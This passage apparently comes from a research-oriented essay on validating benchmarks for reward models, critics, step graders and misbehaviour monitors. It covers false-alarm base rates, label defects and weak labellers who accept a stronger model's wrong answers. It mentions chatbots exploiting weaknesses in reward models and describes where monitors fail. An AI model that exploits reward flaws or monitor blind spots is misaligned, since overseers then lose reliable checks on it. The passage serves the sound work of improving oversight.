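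The expense is hard to avoid if developers will use the scores to choose a reward model for training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, with similar scores on three benchmarks. When each served as the reward model in reinforcement learning, the reward rose steadily, but the quality of the chatbot trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *R-Align* concludes that existing benchmarks lack predictive validity. One pair of judges can't establish that conclusion, but it shows that similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar training results.

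### One average or a profile

A developer usually has to choose one reward model, and an average score makes that easy. Averages are also more stable than their parts, because errors on different tests partly cancel out. For general language models, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that pooling more scores improved predictions of how models with similar ranks would compare on a held-out benchmark. An average can also combine several things that matter for a decision, as the Apgar score does, rather than measure a single trait.

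How much a plain average says about general skill depends on the pattern of results. If M is the share of variation due to general skill, T the share due to strengths on particular traits, L the share due to label sources, and E the rest, then general skill accounts for

M ÷ (M + T/3 + L/3 + E/9)

of the variation in the average of all nine tests. For the four invented patterns, this is 74% with mostly noise, 40% with different traits, 13% with method and 94% with one general skill. Averaging therefore works well against noise. It does much less against method effects, because a reward model that benefits from one label source does so on all three traits.

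The main objection to an average is that it hides weaknesses. A reward model that scores 95 on mathematics and 55 on factual accuracy has the same average as one that scores 75 on both, but a chatbot trained with the first model may learn to exploit its weakness in factual accuracy. Equal weights can also be misleading. If mathematics scores have a standard deviation of ten points, safety scores have one of two points, and the two are unrelated, mathematics accounts for 100 ÷ 104, or 96%, of the variance in their average, so the ranking would mostly reflect mathematics scores.

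A profile, meaning a separate score for each trait, avoids these problems but can suggest differences that aren't there. If two scores are equally variable, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation).

If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.3, the difference between a model's two scores has a reliability of 0.71. That reliability falls to 0.33 if the correlation is 0.7, so most of a model's apparent strengths and weaknesses would be noise.

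The builder of a suite may report a single average if a general skill accounts for most of the variation in scores, say 80%. A single average is also acceptable if the weights follow from a stated use, the separate scores appear next to it, and the ranking changes little under other reasonable weights. If the traits are distinct and developers will use the suite for different purposes, the builder should report a separate score for each trait, with margins of error, and let developers choose the weights. If the label sources disagree, the builder should find out why before averaging over them.

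### Critics, step-by-step graders and monitors

The same eight steps apply to other oversight models, but the traits and labels change. A critic needs at least two scores, one for finding real faults and one for not inventing any, because a critic that objects to every sentence will find every fault. Labels can come from two sources: faults that builders plant in good answers, and natural faults that experts mark. The benchmark should predict whether answers improve after someone revises them using the critic's comments.

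For a grader that marks each step of a solution, the written definition has to specify how to treat a valid step that follows from an earlier mistake. Labels might come from experts who check each step, or from how often a model that continues from the step reaches the correct answer. The second source measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is valid, so if the two disagree, they may be measuring different traits.

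The misbehaviour that monitors look for is rare, so accuracy on a balanced test set is misleading. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless transcripts. If half the transcripts contain misbehaviour, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, fewer than 9% are. The suite should therefore report how much misbehaviour the monitor catches at a fixed false alarm rate. It also needs thousands of harmless transcripts, because 300 would produce only about three false alarms at a rate of 1%.

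The label must also depend on information the monitor can see. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector of AI misbehaviour and audits 24 benchmarks. Eight had a defect that could make labels wrong, and in four of those the label depended on information missing from the detector's input. In one part of the audit, a reader judged only 35% of 169 cases to be the detector's own errors. That percentage is uncertain because there was only one reader, but low scores on such benchmarks may be weak evidence about a monitor's quality.

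Evidence from real outcomes will often be unavailable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the approach of Salaudeen and colleagues to tests of dangerous behaviour, but leaves out criterion validity because there is no accepted standard to compare the tests with. The builder of a monitor may therefore have to make a narrower claim, such as that the monitor detects certain kinds of misbehaviour in simulated tasks.

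### When the labellers know less than the model

Validation is harder when the model being assessed is more capable than the people or models that supply the labels. Suppose half of its answers are wrong and the labellers accept 20% of the wrong ones. A perfect judge would disagree with 10% of the labels and score 90%, while a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the labellers would score 100%.

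These mistakes are unlikely to be random. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), false acceptances made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 set-ups, although one pair of weaker models wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers about equally often. More labellers of the same kind would probably accept many of the same wrong answers. Relying on agreement between strong models isn't safe either, because they can make the same mistake.

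Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check, such as writing a proof that a program can verify or code that must pass thorough tests. For others, the benchmark's builder can plant mistakes and so know the correct label without being able to solve the problem. But planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, as Malik and colleagues found with reward models when they built RewardBench 2. For some predictions and plans, the builder can wait for the outcome.

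Builders can also measure how quickly labels get worse as labelers fall further behind the model in skill. They could have groups with different levels of skill label a strong model's solutions to problems with known answers, then compare each group's labels with those answers. If false acceptances rise from 5% to 20% as the gap widens, labels from people even further behind the model deserve less trust. How much less is uncertain, because the experiment covers only gaps small enough for someone to know the right answer.
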